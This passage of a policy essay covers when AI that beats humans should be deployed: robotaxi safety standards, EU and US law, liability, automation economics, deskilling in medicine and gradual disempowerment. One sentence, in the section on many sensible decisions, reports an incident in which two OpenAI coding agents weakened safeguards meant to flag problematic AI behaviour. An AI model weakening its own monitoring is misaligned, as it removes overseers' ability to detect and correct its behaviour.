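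The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems without comparing them to human performance. Article 15 requires a system to be resilient to errors and faults and to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, reject its output and stop it. The provider must show that the system meets these requirements before selling it, though for many uses the provider does the assessment itself.

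A system could meet these requirements and still be worse than the people it replaces. Even a system that is much better than people has to be open to human oversight, including where checking lowers accuracy, as it did in some of the medical experiments. The two articles matter more for medical software than for driverless cars, which they don't govern directly because the AI Act leaves vehicles mostly to separate legislation.

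Companies don't yet have to comply with either article. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and emergency triage, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The technical standards meant to guide companies were late, and so were the national bodies meant to check compliance.

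The new timetable gives companies a reason to deploy early. A system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A company that sells triage software to private hospitals in November 2027 could avoid requirements that a more cautious rival launching a month later would face.

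American federal law deals with unsafe self-driving vehicles mostly after they are on the road. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet equipment standards, which cover things like brakes and lights, but no federal agency tests whether the software drives well. If a defect creates an unreasonable risk to safety, the manufacturer must recall the vehicles. NHTSA can order a recall if the company refuses, but it has to prove the defect if the company disputes it. States can require their own permits, as California does. Federal regulators are stricter about some other uses of AI. The FDA, for example, required a trial of IDx-DR before letting it diagnose patients alone.

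| Rules | Comparator | Who must show what | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| German commission | Human driving, unspecified | Licensing must promise less harm; the state licenses and monitors | Before licensing |
| British Act and draft principles | Careful and competent drivers | The company must satisfy the government that the vehicle drives safely and legally | Before authorisation, with yearly reviews of the fleet |
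| UN regulation | A competent and careful driver | The manufacturer must show there is no unreasonable risk | Before approval, with monitoring afterwards |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | None | The provider must show appropriate accuracy and effective human oversight | Before sale, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| US federal vehicle law | None | The regulator must show a dangerous defect if the company disputes it | After release |

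Relying on recalls lets useful systems reach the road sooner and reveals faults that no examiner thought to test for. But someone has to encounter each fault first, and a recall may not fix it, as Waymo's school bus and freeway repairs show. Britain has been more cautious. According to Allchorne and colleagues, no vehicle had been listed as automated under its earlier 2018 law by June 2026, while Waymo was driving millions of miles a week in America. If Waymo's cars would be as safe in Britain, that caution has led to injuries they could have prevented.

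A city may also want to regulate more than crash risk. The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) includes congestion, accessibility and passenger safeguarding among its criteria for consenting to driverless passenger services.

### How safe people want the machine to be

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people about different levels of road risk. Some considered cars with human drivers and others considered self-driving cars. According to CleanTechnica's *Autonomous Cars* (2018), the respondents lived in Tianjin, China, and chose one of four answers for each level of risk, from "never accept" to "fully accept".

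The researchers then compared the risk that the same share of people would accept from each kind of car. To be tolerable, self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. Half the respondents hoped for about one-hundredth of today's risk.

Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes would meet the lower of these standards, and even its 95% reduction in serious ones falls well short of the higher. The comparison is rough, because the survey was about deaths in China. The researchers themselves called their results "not conclusive" in an interview, *Self-Driving Cars Can’t Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*

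In *How safe is safe enough?*, Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021) looked for the reasons behind such demands in three studies with 4,566 Americans. In the first, 1,745 people said how safe a ride-sharing car would have to be before they would ride in it. A random half were asked about a self-driving car and the rest about a human driver with a known safety record. Only 11% would accept a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver, the level at which RAND's modelling supported releasing the cars.

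The same people thought highly of their own driving. The median respondent thought that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove like them. Those who rated themselves higher also demanded more of the car. The scale didn't let anyone rate themselves below average, so a second study asked 896 people to rank themselves among American drivers. The median respondent ranked themselves as safer than 76% of those drivers.

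The third study casts doubt on the idea that people reject safe machines because they overrate themselves. The researchers told half of 1,925 participants that most people wrongly believe they are better than average. Those participants ranked themselves at about the 61st percentile, compared with the 73rd for the others. They also became less demanding of human drivers, but their demands of self-driving cars did not change significantly.

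On average, participants in that study wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers and a hired human driver to be safer than 68%. The 11-point gap is evidence of *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to rely on a machine even when it performs as well as a person. But participants also wanted the human driver to be well above average, so much of the demand for extra safety is not specific to machines.

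Participants in these studies said whether they would ride in the car, not whether the government should allow it. Someone may refuse to use a robotaxi and still be glad that drunk drivers can. The participants were also answering about imaginary cars, and real passengers may choose differently.

Recent British research addressed the legal standard more directly. The government held six workshops in three places and found moderate support for using the careful and competent driver as the standard. Support was stronger once participants understood that such a driver is better than average. The Department for Transport also cites a survey by the research company DG Cities, in which many respondents did not treat safety as a priority. Even so, the survey found that a standard above careful and competent could raise support significantly. Describing the vehicles' safety features worked better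 than pointing out human error.

Evidence that acceptance rises with use is thin. Shariff and colleagues mention only anecdotes of nervous passengers who relaxed once they were in the car, and people who choose to ride are probably less worried to begin with. The German commission cites electronically controlled lifts, which people feared at first and now use without a thought. But acceptance can also fall. The share of Americans who told the American Automobile Association that they were too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018, after an Uber test car killed a pedestrian.

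### Bias and good reasons

People may also judge safety devices especially harshly when they cause harm. Shariff and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants preferred a vaccine with a 2% chance of not working to one with a 1% chance of not working and a 0.01% chance of causing harm, even though the second would fail or harm about half as many people. If voters treat driverless cars the same way, a government that follows their preferences will let more people die.

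Not all of the extra demands are bias, however. Survey participants have to accept the stated safety figure, while people in real life have to wonder whether it is right. It might be wrong, for example, because every car in a fleet can have the same fault.

Suppose human drivers in a city kill 10 people a year in unrelated crashes. A robotaxi fleet replacing them would kill 5 a year in ordinary crashes, but each year there is a 1% chance that a shared fault kills 500 people at once. The expected number of deaths per year is 5 + 0.01 × 500 = 10, the same as for human drivers. Yet there is a 90% chance that the fault won't appear in the first 10 years, and during that time the fleet will look twice as safe as human drivers. A regulator who knew about this kind of risk would be right to require a record at least twice as good as the human one.

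That margin depends on how quickly someone can stop the fleet. If the company could stop its cars after 20 deaths, the expected total would fall to 5.2 deaths a year and the regulator would need hardly any margin. Shared software also lets engineers repair every car at once. The risk of shared faults is therefore a strong reason to require a reliable way to stop the cars, but a weaker reason to require that they be several times safer than people.

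Blame for a crash is harder to place when a machine was driving. The cause might be the manufacturer's software, the operator's maintenance, a supplier's sensor or a remote agent's answer. This is a good reason for the law to decide in advance who pays, but a poor reason to require machines to crash less often than human drivers, because a death is no less of a loss to the family when someone is easier to blame.

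Bystanders haven't agreed to share the road with either robotaxis or human drivers. But most adults who face danger from other people's driving also drive, so they impose a similar risk in return and get the same benefit. Pedestrians have no such exchange with a company that puts them at risk for profit. If robotaxis make pedestrians safer, it is hard to see what pedestrians could object to. If robotaxis put them in more danger, the company needs a better justification than lower risks for its passengers.

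### When fewer people die, but different ones

Suppose human drivers would kill 100 people in a region next year, and driverless cars would kill 60, of whom 40 would have died either way. The other 20 would have lived if people had kept driving. Switching to driverless cars therefore saves 60 of the 100 people human drivers would have killed, but kills 20 others.

If only the total number of deaths matters, the region should switch. Each life has equal value, and keeping human drivers to protect the 20 would lead to 60 other deaths.

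The argument on behalf of the 20 is that one person's survival doesn't compensate another for dying. A surgeon may not kill one patient to provide organs for three others, although the ratio is the same. The 20 would die because somebody chose to deploy the cars, while the 60 would have died in crashes the company had no part in.

The German commission took a position between these two. It rejected "offsetting" victims by sacrificing one person to save several. But it thought programming cars to minimise the number of victims could be justified if this reduced every road user's risk equally. Before the crash, when nobody knows who the victims will be, everyone has a reason to want the lower risk. The commission compared this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand. It was writing about how to program cars for unavoidable collisions, but its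 reasoning also applies to the decision to deploy them.

The distribution of risk before anyone dies is then what matters. Suppose 900,000 of the region's million people mostly travel by car, the other 100,000 mostly walk, and both groups face the same risk under human driving.

| | Human driving | Driverless cars, risk falls evenly | Driverless cars, all 20 new victims are walkers |
|---|---|---|---|
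| Deaths per million car travellers | 100 | 60 | 33 |
| Deaths per million walkers | 100 | 60 | 300 |
| Total deaths | 100 | 60 | 60 |

When the risk falls evenly, the 20 people killed had been as likely as anyone else to be among those saved, so they would have had good reason to accept the cars. Their families deserve compensation and an explanation, but the 20 deaths don't justify keeping a more dangerous system. In the last column, the walkers' risk has tripled so that other people can travel more safely, and the walkers can reasonably object to that even before anyone has died.

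It is also hard to justify a veto on the grounds that particular victims would otherwise have lived. Fatal crashes often depend on split-second timing, and replacing many of a region's drivers would change the timing of almost every journey. Nearly all the 60 victims might then be people who would have lived under human driving. A new roundabout or a lower speed limit changes who dies in the same way, and hardly anyone considers that a reason to reject such measures.

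The commission's condition that risk fall equally across groups is probably too strict. Cars that cut passengers' risk by 60% and pedestrians' risk by 30% would fail it, although both groups would be safer. Britain's draft principles would have vehicles avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". That is closer to the right test, but "disproportionate" allows some increase, and the draft doesn't specify how much. A simpler rule would be that no large group should face a higher risk than before.

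### Making the deployer pay

Liability can partly replace a deployment threshold set by a regulator, because a company that has to pay for the harm its system causes will lose money if it releases the system too early. Suppose human driving causes harm worth 15 cents a mile, and a robotaxi company earns 10 cents a mile before paying for crashes. If its cars are only as safe as human drivers, it loses 5 cents a mile and has a reason to wait. It breaks even when its cars are a third safer, which lowers the harm to 10 cents a mile.

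Liability also gives the company a reason to keep improving after release. Cutting the harm from 10 cents a mile to 5 would save it 5 cents a mile. Under a fixed threshold, a company that has already passed gains nothing by reducing harm further.

But the break-even point depends on profit. If the company saved so much on drivers' wages that it earned 20 cents a mile, it could release cars that were a third more dangerous than human drivers and still break even. An economist might accept this if the victims received full compensation, but nobody can compensate a person who has died. Liability therefore works best alongside a minimum standard, such as Britain's careful and competent driver.

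It also matters which harms the company has to pay for. The German commission wanted to shift responsibility from motorists to manufacturers and operators, who would have to monitor and improve systems they had already sold. But it compared driverless cars to airbags, and said a manufacturer that has done everything reasonable to reduce the risk would not be liable for a death that happens anyway. Under that rule, many of the 60 victims' families might get nothing. *Strict liability*, under which the company pays whether or not it was careless, would compensate all 60 families, and no court would have to work out which 20 victims would otherwise have lived.

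Britain's 2018 law makes the insurer pay first when a listed automated vehicle injures someone while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. This lets an injured pedestrian be compensated without a long dispute about software. However, the arrangement had no practical effect because no vehicles were listed.

Insurers can also base premiums on a company's safety record. The Department for Transport cites a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than the overall driving population. An insurer could reasonably charge Waymo much less per mile than ordinary drivers, and charge a newcomer with no record much more. The newcomer would then have a reason to start with a small fleet, or to collect better evidence first, even where the law lets it deploy immediately.

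## Jobs, skills and later decisions to automate

A deployment that looks right for a single task can have effects that its error rate doesn't measure. An insurer can put a price on a robotaxi's crashes, but it is harder to price what happens to the people who used to drive, or how one successful system affects the decision about the next.

### Tasks and jobs

A job consists of many tasks, so software that does one of them better than people may leave most of the job in place. Economists measure a job's *exposure* to AI by the share of its tasks that AI could do or greatly speed up. Eloundou and colleagues estimated in 2023 that language models could affect at least half the tasks of about 19% of US workers. Imas warns in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* that people misread such figures, taking "80% exposed" to mean that 80% of the job will disappear.

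Automating a job one task at a time makes sense only if the tasks are independent. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) study jobs in which the quality of each task affects the value of all the others. The title refers to the O-ring, a rubber seal whose failure led to the breakup of the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986.

In the model, a worker divides *h* hours among *n* tasks, and the quality of each task is *a* times the hours spent on it. Output is all the qualities multiplied together. If machines take over *k* of the tasks and do each with quality θ, the worker spreads the same hours over the tasks that are left:

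output = θ^k × (a × h / (n − k))^(n − k)

Suppose someone works eight hours on four tasks, two hours on a task gives a quality of 1, and output is the product of the four qualities. Output is then 1. If a machine takes over one task and does it equally well, the worker has two hours and 40 minutes for each of the other three. The quality of each rises to 1.33, and output rises to 1.33³, or 2.37.

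| Tasks automated | Hours for each remaining task | Output if the machine is half as good | Output if it is equally good | Output if it is five times as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 1.19 | 2.37 | 11.9 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 100 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.5 | 4 | 500 |
| 4 | – | 0.06 | 1 | 625 |

If a worker splits the day equally among four tasks, automating just one raises output even when the machine does it half as well, because the worker has more time for the other three. Once three tasks are automated, the worker can spend all day on the last one and do it four times as well as before, so a machine that only matches the worker's original performance should never take it over. Even software that beats a person doing all four tasks may do worse than the same person doing only one.

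But the last column shows that once the machine is more than four times as good as the worker originally was, the employer does better without the worker. In this model, workers can become steadily more valuable until shortly before employers no longer need them.

The assumption that twice the time gives twice the quality is extreme. If extra time made no difference, a machine as good as a human would save time without improving the result. Partial automation raises the value of human work only where attention is scarce, as it plausibly is for a doctor or a negotiator.

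The model also implies that firms automate tasks in groups rather than one at a time. If each equally good machine costs 1.45 units of output, automating one task loses 0.08 units, while automating two gains 0.10, so a firm should buy both machines or neither. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) reaches a similar result from the order of the steps in a job, finding that automating a step is worthwhile only if AI can also do the steps next to it. An employer may therefore change little for years and then automate a large part of a job at once.

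Higher output per worker doesn't guarantee more jobs. Imas imagines ten workers who each make one calculator a day and then learn to make ten. If customers want no more calculators than before, the firm will dismiss nine workers. If lower prices increase sales more than tenfold, it will hire more.

Imas thinks truck drivers are in a worse position than most office workers because a long-haul driver's job consists mainly of one task. Automating it saves the whole wage, which gives companies a strong reason to try. About three million Americans drive trucks. Taxi drivers are in a similar position. They also help their passengers, but a robotaxi company may stop offering that help.

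The O-ring model does not imply that people will always hold the last task. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines keep improving as data accumulates, and the economy eventually becomes fully automated even when tasks depend on each other. The O-ring result describes a stage of automation, and nobody knows how long that stage will last.

### The radiologist forecast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the job better within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*). The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, distinguishes Hinton's prediction about a diagnostic task, which was within Hinton's expertise, from his advice about a profession, which depended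 on many other things.

The ten years have passed, and the advice was wrong. CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study* reports that there were more radiology jobs in 2025 than five years earlier, and that the US government expects employment to grow 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations. Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* in 2025 that hospitals had offered a record 1,208 training places that year. She put average pay at $520,000, while Quiroz-Gutierrez gives a 2025 average of $571,000 for American radiologists. Mousa's figure is 48% higher than in 2015, but prices rose by roughly 35% over that decade, so the real increase was about a tenth.

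This fits the O-ring model but is a weak test of it, partly because AI has not taken over the reading of most scans. Regulators have authorised hundreds of radiology tools, but a radiologist usually still reads the images, as at least one did for every woman in the MASAI trial. Hospitals also need a doctor who can sign the report and answer for it in court. An ageing population needs more scans, and *New Commentary Challenges Outdated Claims About Imaging Use and the Radiologist Workforce* (Gonzalez, 2026) describes rising workloads. Pay would probably have risen for these reasons even if AI had freed no time.

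The technologists who operate the scanners are also in short supply. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, puts the shortfall in the San Francisco Bay Area at 600. Reading scans faster is of limited use to patients who are still waiting to be scanned.

Bad advice of this kind does lasting damage. A young doctor writing in The New Republic knew several people who chose other careers because of such predictions. An American radiologist trains for about five years after medical school, so a country that had closed its training programmes in 2016 could not have reversed the decision quickly. Given the uncertainty, it was sensible to keep training radiologists while developing the software, because a shortage would have left patients waiting for diagnoses, which is worse than some wasted years of study.

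### Automation that saves little

Gans's *The Last Ten Per Cent* summarises a framework by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo for assessing what society gets in return when a machine takes someone's work. Automation displaces workers from existing tasks, but innovation can create new tasks that people do better than machines. Lower costs can also raise demand and bring some jobs back.

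Acemoglu and Restrepo worry most about what they call *so-so* technologies, which are just good enough for firms to adopt. Their examples include automated telephone menus and supermarket self-checkouts, where customers do part of the work themselves. Suppose a call-centre worker costs $20 an hour and software can handle the same calls for $19. The firm has a reason to switch, but the worker loses $20 an hour and everyone else gains $1. If the software cost $5, the firm would save $15 an hour, which could go into lower prices or new hiring. The displaced worker would be no better off, but far more money would be available to create other work.

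A robotaxi that is 10% safer than a human driver displaces as many drivers as one that is 90% safer. The case for deploying early to save lives still holds, since a death is worse than a lost job. But when a system is only slightly better than people at a task where little is at stake, the case for deploying it immediately is weak if many people will lose their livelihoods.

### Skills that people stop using

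*Deskilling* can make a reversible decision to automate irreversible, because the people who would take over from the machine are no longer good enough. The best-known medical evidence comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues. Four Polish centres introduced software that analyses the video during a colonoscopy and marks possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Doctors used it in some examinations and not in others.

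The researchers compared unassisted examinations from the three months before the software arrived with those from the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| | Examinations | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before, without AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Unassisted detection fell by 6 percentage points, or about a fifth. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 points, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

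Lost skill isn't the only possible explanation for the fall in detection. The software wasn't assigned to centres at random, and the patients may have differed in ways that the researchers' adjustments missed. The centres also performed 74% more examinations in the second period, and doctors find fewer growths when they hurry. Three months seems a short time in which to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. Detection with the software was also lower than it had been before the centres introduced it, although randomised trials have generally found that such software raises detection while it is in use. This suggests that something else had changed at the centres. A trial could separate the explanations by giving the software to randomly chosen centres and later testing all the doctors without it.

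If the doctors really did lose skill, a hospital could easily miss it. A manager who looked only at the second period would see detection rates of 25.3% with the software and 22.4% without it, and might conclude that the software was helping, although the gap is small enough to be chance. Compared with the first period, detection had got worse. The baseline has to come from before the software arrived, because using the software may have changed how well doctors perform without it.

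Evidence from other fields is suggestive, but it measures different things. *The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) cites an experiment in which students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 later scored 17% lower than other students on an exam without it. This was more a failure to acquire a skill than the loss of one. A version of the software that gave hints instead of answers removed the deficit. The paper also cites a simulator study in which 38% of airline pilots failed basic tests of situational awareness after long use of autopilots, although their manual skills held up well.

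Relying on AI may be a more serious problem for trainees than for experienced radiologists. An experienced radiologist once knew how to read a scan alone, but a trainee who has always had AI may never learn. In *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, Wu (2026) accepts that experts should hand over work that machines do reliably, but argues that nobody can safely delegate a task without understanding it well enough to notice the machine's mistakes.

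Losing a skill is harmless if nobody will need it again, as with extracting square roots by hand. It matters when a person has to check the machine or take over if it fails. In those cases, hospitals can require staff to practise regularly without the software, though they will miss some cases it would have helped them catch. If the software raises detection by 5 percentage points, doing a fifth of examinations without it lowers average detection by one point. Practising on recorded cases would avoid most of that loss, though it might preserve less of the skill.

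### A model of dependence

Park and colleagues built a mathematical model to predict when this kind of loss becomes catastrophic. Let *H* be human capability and *D* the share of work that people delegate to AI, both between 0 and 1. Capability changes at the rate:

α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first part of the equation is learning, which needs practice, so it stops when people delegate everything. It is also slow when they have little skill to build on. The second part is forgetting, which speeds up as they delegate more. The constants α and β set the speeds of learning and forgetting, and ε, which is 0.01, allows a little learning from scratch. In another equation, people delegate more when the AI's capability, *K*, exceeds their own and when others around them delegate.

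The simulations also assume that AI can do 70% of the tasks, that people feel moderate pressure to copy each other, and that the AI fails 5% of the time. Under these assumptions, human capability stays above 0.80 when *K* is below 0.80. It drops to 0.59 when *K* is 0.85, to 0.16 at 0.90 and to 0.05 at 0.95. Requiring people to do 20% of tasks themselves preserves 92% more capability than in the baseline simulation.

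The evidence for this sudden collapse is thin. Park and colleagues fitted the forgetting rate separately to the Polish doctors, the students, the pilots and people who navigate by GPS. All four fitted values match simple exponential decay with *D* at 1, meaning that people had handed over everything. For the doctors, a forgetting rate of 0.02 a week for 12 weeks gives:

1 − e^(−0.02 × 12) = 21%

But those doctors used the software in about half their examinations, and even then they steered the instrument and looked for growths themselves. As Park and colleagues acknowledge, one adjustable number can always be set to fit a single observation. These cases therefore can't distinguish a sudden collapse from a gradual decline.

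The paper's broader test compares school mathematics scores with internet adoption in 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. The model fits the data well with only three parameters, but internet adoption is a poor measure of how much mathematics pupils delegate, and the 2022 scores followed long school closures during the pandemic.

The prediction that lost skill is almost impossible to recover depends on people learning very slowly when they have almost no skill. Children start with almost none and learn quickly because skilled adults teach them. The prediction is therefore more plausible for a society with no teachers left than for a hospital that can hire one. The model is useful for showing how delegation and forgetting could reinforce each other, but it gives no good reason to treat 0.85 as a limit for real AI systems.

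### How one deployment changes the next

A company with a good record can get permission to deploy its system more widely. California let Waymo drive in a larger area after the company's cars had spent years on the state's roads.

Legal precedent makes approval easier for later developers. When the FDA authorised IDx-DR to diagnose diabetic eye disease on its own in 2018, it created a new category of device. Later developers could seek clearance by showing that their product was substantially equivalent to an existing one in that category, and a rival system, EyeArt, gained clearance this way in 2020. EyeArt's developer still needed trial results, but didn't have to persuade the FDA that software should make the diagnosis at all.

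People also reorganise their work around a machine. Imas describes "dark warehouses" abroad that were designed from the start for machines and run around the clock with very few people. Their owners can't easily go back to human workers. Research teams can come to rely on a system without rebuilding anything. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how the company's own researchers use coding agents, AI systems that write and run software with little supervision. Asked a hypothetical survey question, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's staff to keep the agents, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, tracks how fast that use is growing.

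Aviation has long had to deal with automation weakening pilots' manual skills. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration warned airlines that continuous use of automatic flight systems could erode pilots' ability to recover an aircraft by hand, and encouraged them to let pilots fly manually when conditions allowed. Without such practice, each improvement in the autopilot leaves pilots less able to take over and makes further automation look more attractive.

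Competition can force a company to deploy before it wants to. Google had kept its most capable chatbots away from the public, partly because of their errors. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google announced a rival, Bard, within ten weeks. An early advertisement for Bard contained a factual mistake about a space telescope.

A failure can slow automation at companies that had no part in it. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018, Toyota suspended its own automated-driving tests on American public roads. That pause did not hold the field back for long, since Waymo began charging passengers in Phoenix that December. The collapse of the expert-systems industry around 1990 did more lasting damage, because investors lost interest in much of AI for years.

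The first AI system's track record and the precedent it sets give regulators some reason to approve the next one. People also face pressure to adopt the next system, whether or not it is any good, because employers have rebuilt workplaces around the first one, workers have lost skills, and rivals are unwilling to wait. Anyone deciding on a first deployment should try to limit those pressures, for example by keeping the old service running in some places.

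### How far success on one task carries over

OpenAI's report gives reason to doubt that a system trusted with one task should be trusted with the next. Between August 1 and October 18, 2026, the company's agents succeeded without human help in an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but in an estimated 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users. A manager who let the agents write that code unaided because they monitored training runs well would have seen them fail about three times in four.

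These success rates don't compare the agents with people, so 79% doesn't make the agents superhuman at monitoring. The rates do show why an average is a poor basis for permitting deployment. If a project needed both monitoring and serving code, and the outcomes were independent, the agents would complete it unaided about 20% of the time (0.79 × 0.25). A person who always got the serving code right would raise that to 79%. This is the O-ring effect in a real workplace, and for now it makes the person who can write serving code very valuable.

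The gap may not last. The agents' unaided success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they gave the agents, so the figures don't isolate the improvement in ability. Researchers who trust an agent more may give it harder work, in which case the true improvement is larger. They may also have learned which tasks to avoid giving it, which would make the true improvement smaller. Either way, anyone who decides to withhold a task from AI needs to review that decision within months.

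### When many sensible decisions add up

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing it. Governments and companies serve people partly because laws and elections force them to, and partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. Whenever AI takes over one of these roles, institutions need people a little less. These losses of influence reinforce each other, because people with less economic power also find it harder to change the law.

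An ordinary job such as lorry driving can carry political influence. In September 2000, British lorry drivers and farmers blockaded fuel depots, and the government froze fuel duty later that year. If lorries were driverless, drivers would have no such leverage. Some people would welcome that, since a blockade is a rough way to make policy. But nobody asks the people who approve driverless lorries to consider this loss of influence, and the same is true of thousands of similar decisions.

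One argument for deploying AI task by task is that people can review each step and reverse the bad ones, as they sometimes do. The payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer service agents. In 2025 its chief executive admitted that cost-cutting had lowered quality, and the company began recruiting people again. *How AI Is Reconfiguring Work in India* (2026) treats such reversals as one of the standard ways AI changes jobs.

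Reviewing each step works well for harm that shows up in the system under review, but it can miss harm that comes from many steps combined. For example, a hospital that automates triage can hire triage nurses from elsewhere only until the other hospitals have automated triage too. The review can also compare AI with human performance that automation has already weakened, as might have happened in Poland. And the reviewers may depend on AI themselves. EconoTimes reports that, according to an OpenAI incident report from October 2026, two of the company's coding agents weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

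Somebody therefore also has to review the combined effect of these approvals. A health ministry could count how many hospitals can still run triage without software, and refuse further approvals if the number falls too low. Kulveit and colleagues describe a process that might happen, but there isn't yet enough evidence to tell how likely it is. Their argument is a good reason to measure what people can still do for themselves, though a weak reason to block an individual system such as a safer car.

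In November 2026, the dispute moved from academic papers to the heads of AI companies. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported for Axios that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, think humanity will and often should hand authority to superintelligent AI. People who hold this view argue that once driverless cars are shown statistically to be safer, people should drive much less, and that the same logic will apply when AI is better at curing diseases or preventing disasters. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that society would want to turn safety-critical cases over to AI, and that people should stay in charge in many cases even if they make worse decisions.

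Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, rejected any handover of society to AI. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, for Newsweek, Castro (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, replied that it was absurd to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, but Axios stood by its report. Amodei said he opposes letting AI govern society, and distinguished this from letting it complete a task from beginning to end, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software.

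Amodei said it might make sense to slow or stop deployments that threaten severe job losses or that let AI develop more powerful AI without enough supervision, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026). The second limit affects his own company, Anthropic, where Claude wrote more than 90% of the code in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). All three executives sell systems that automate more and more work, so their products are better evidence of what they will do than their statements are.

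The distinction between performing a task and governing is sound, and it weakens the argument from driverless cars. Nearly everyone agrees that fewer crashes are better, so a crash record can show that a car drives better than a person. Voters disagree about what taxes are for, and a system's skill at reaching a goal doesn't entitle it to choose the goal. Until somebody settled that disagreement, no record could show that software sets taxes better than people do.

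Many decisions contain some of each, however. Triage software completes a task, but it also has to rank a young patient with a small chance of dying against an old one with a larger chance. People are still governing if the hospital sets that priority openly and the software applies it, but not if the priority comes from the developer's training data and nobody notices, even though a doctor signs every decision. Mills also reports that Amodei thinks fully autonomous weapons may be needed if adversaries deploy them first. A rival's choice would then determine what a democracy delegates to AI, which is hard to reconcile with keeping the decision in human hands.

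EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society's Future* (2026) reports that AI executives agree people should keep authority, but differ over whether people might give it up or become unable to use it. The historian Yuval Noah Harari fears that people will become unable to use it because finance, politics and science will be too complicated for anyone to understand. A law that reserves final decisions for people would not prevent that. It would help more to require institutions to name people who could take a task back before handing it to AI, and to test regularly afterwards whether those people still can.

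## Whether narrow systems can take the place of general ones

Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody should build superintelligent AI, because systems that each do one job better than people could supply most of what people want from AI. On this view, the success of narrow systems is a reason not to build general ones.

### Yampolskiy's test

In an online discussion in 2013, Yampolskiy wrote that expert systems for particular domains could deliver most conceivable benefits without artificial general intelligence (AGI). When a reader asked how to tell the two apart, he answered that a system is domain-specific if nobody can switch it to another domain without redesigning it. Deep Blue would never learn to sort mail from demonstrations, whereas an average person can learn to cook, drive or look after children, sometimes just by watching.

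This test is stricter than asking what a system was built or approved to do. A general-purpose language model fails it even if a hospital approves the model only for triage. A Waymo robotaxi passes, even though the company used a general model to train one of its components.

In September 2026, on the podcast The Great Simplification, Yampolskiy argued that narrow systems are safer because engineers can list their likely mistakes and test for each one. A flight-scheduling tool, for example, might choose a departure after the traveller needs to arrive. In his view, nobody can write such a list for a system that invents new physics. He would pick a problem such as protein folding (predicting a protein's shape) and train a model to do only that. A person would then use the results to look for cures.

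Testing a narrow system is harder than the flight example suggests. Driving and Go are both narrow tasks, but Waymo's engineers missed the school bus fault and years of play didn't expose KataGo's blind spot. Narrowness limits the damage from faults more reliably than it makes them easy to find. KataGo's worst mistake loses a game, and a fault in a robotaxi can kill people on the road, but the same system can't also give bad medical advice.

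Yampolskiy has changed his view of what is practical. In 2013 he thought that giving up AGI was desirable but impractical, and he wanted expert boards to review research proposals for signs that they might lead to AGI. By 2026 he wanted a permanent ban on general superintelligence and said that not building something is easy. He compares a superintelligence that stays under control to a perpetual motion machine, because it could never be allowed to make a mistake, even after improving itself or being hacked.

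That comparison depends on a single mistake being fatal. People recovered from the failures of Waymo's cars because they could park the fleet. If they could also recover from most mistakes by a superintelligence, control would have to be very good but not perfect. Yampolskiy answers that a system much smarter than everyone combined wouldn't let them recover.

### Many services in place of one agent

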